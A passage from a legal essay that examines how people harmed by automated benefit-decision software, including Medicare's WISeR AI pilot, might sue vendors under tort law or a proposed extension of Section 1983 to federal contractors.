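A product liability claim would not depend on the Constitution, because a company can owe damages for a dangerous product regardless of who bought it. The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial harm. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, finds that the rule gives software developers near-immunity. Courts have let claims proceed when faulty code burned a patient's heart or stalled a truck in a junction, but much software can cause only financial harm.

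Calling software a product does not solve this. According to White and Williams' *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation*, the court in a case about a cyberattack on CDK, which supplies software to car dealers, agreed that software is a product but still dismissed the tort claims. The customer's side was left with its contract, which someone like Ruiz does not have. Bexis (2023), writing for defence lawyers, reports that claims treating electronic data as a product have mostly failed under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, but have had some success in negligence.

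Someone who lost home care and then developed bedsores would have a stronger claim, because bedsores are a physical injury. She would still have to prove that the lost hours of care caused them and that the vendor owed her a duty of care. Some states also allow more claims for financial loss than others.

One reason for the economic loss rule is that a single error can harm an unlimited number of strangers. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update shut down its users' computers and caused disruption far beyond them. Musser would therefore treat developers like professionals who can commit malpractice, and limit claims to people who have a contract with them or a relationship close to one.

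It is unclear whether Ruiz would be close enough to the vendor. She never chose it or relied on its advice, but it built its model to judge claims like hers. The fear of unlimited liability is also weaker than with CrowdStrike, because the agency knows how many people are in the programme and what each receives. A court could reasonably make an exception for software that decides benefits, though a legislature could do so more clearly.

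### Letting people sue federal vendors

Congress could close the gap that *Malesko* left. Bills introduced since 2021 would add federal authority to Section 1983, so that people could sue anyone who violates the Constitution while acting for the federal government. The fairness argument for this change is strong, because a company that runs the same unlawful system for Ohio and for Medicare could now owe damages to the people in Ohio's programme but none to the Medicare patients.

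The *Malesko* majority thought liability might create a different inequality, because prisoners in government-run prisons cannot sue the government itself under *Bivens*. It also doubted that liability improves behaviour, because all but one of the critics' many examples of abuse in private prisons involved state prisoners, who could already sue under Section 1983. This is weak evidence, since abuse is more likely to come to light where people can sue over it, and the examples were not a representative sample.

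Medicare's AI pilot, WISeR, shows how much such a law would change. If a patient objected to the companies' share of the savings, they would reply that CMS designed the payments. She would also still have to show a property right in care that nobody had approved. Her case would be stronger if a company had sent her a blank decision letter, as Virtix did to some doctors, because CMS never authorised that. She would then have to prove that the letter deprived her of a fair chance to challenge the denial, and that the company had been more than careless.

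So the law would mostly reach vendors that knowingly departed from their instructions or made harmful choices the agency had left to them. Vendors are most to blame in these cases, and existing law gives the people they harm very little recourse.

Congress could make the law more useful with two additions. The first is a fixed minimum payment for each person who lost benefits without adequate notice, like the $500 for each unlawful text under the statute in *Campbell-Ewald*. Claimants would not have to prove the value of every missed meal or late rent payment, and lawyers would have more reason to take small cases. The second is a ban on agencies promising to cover these payments for vendors, so that vendors bear the cost.
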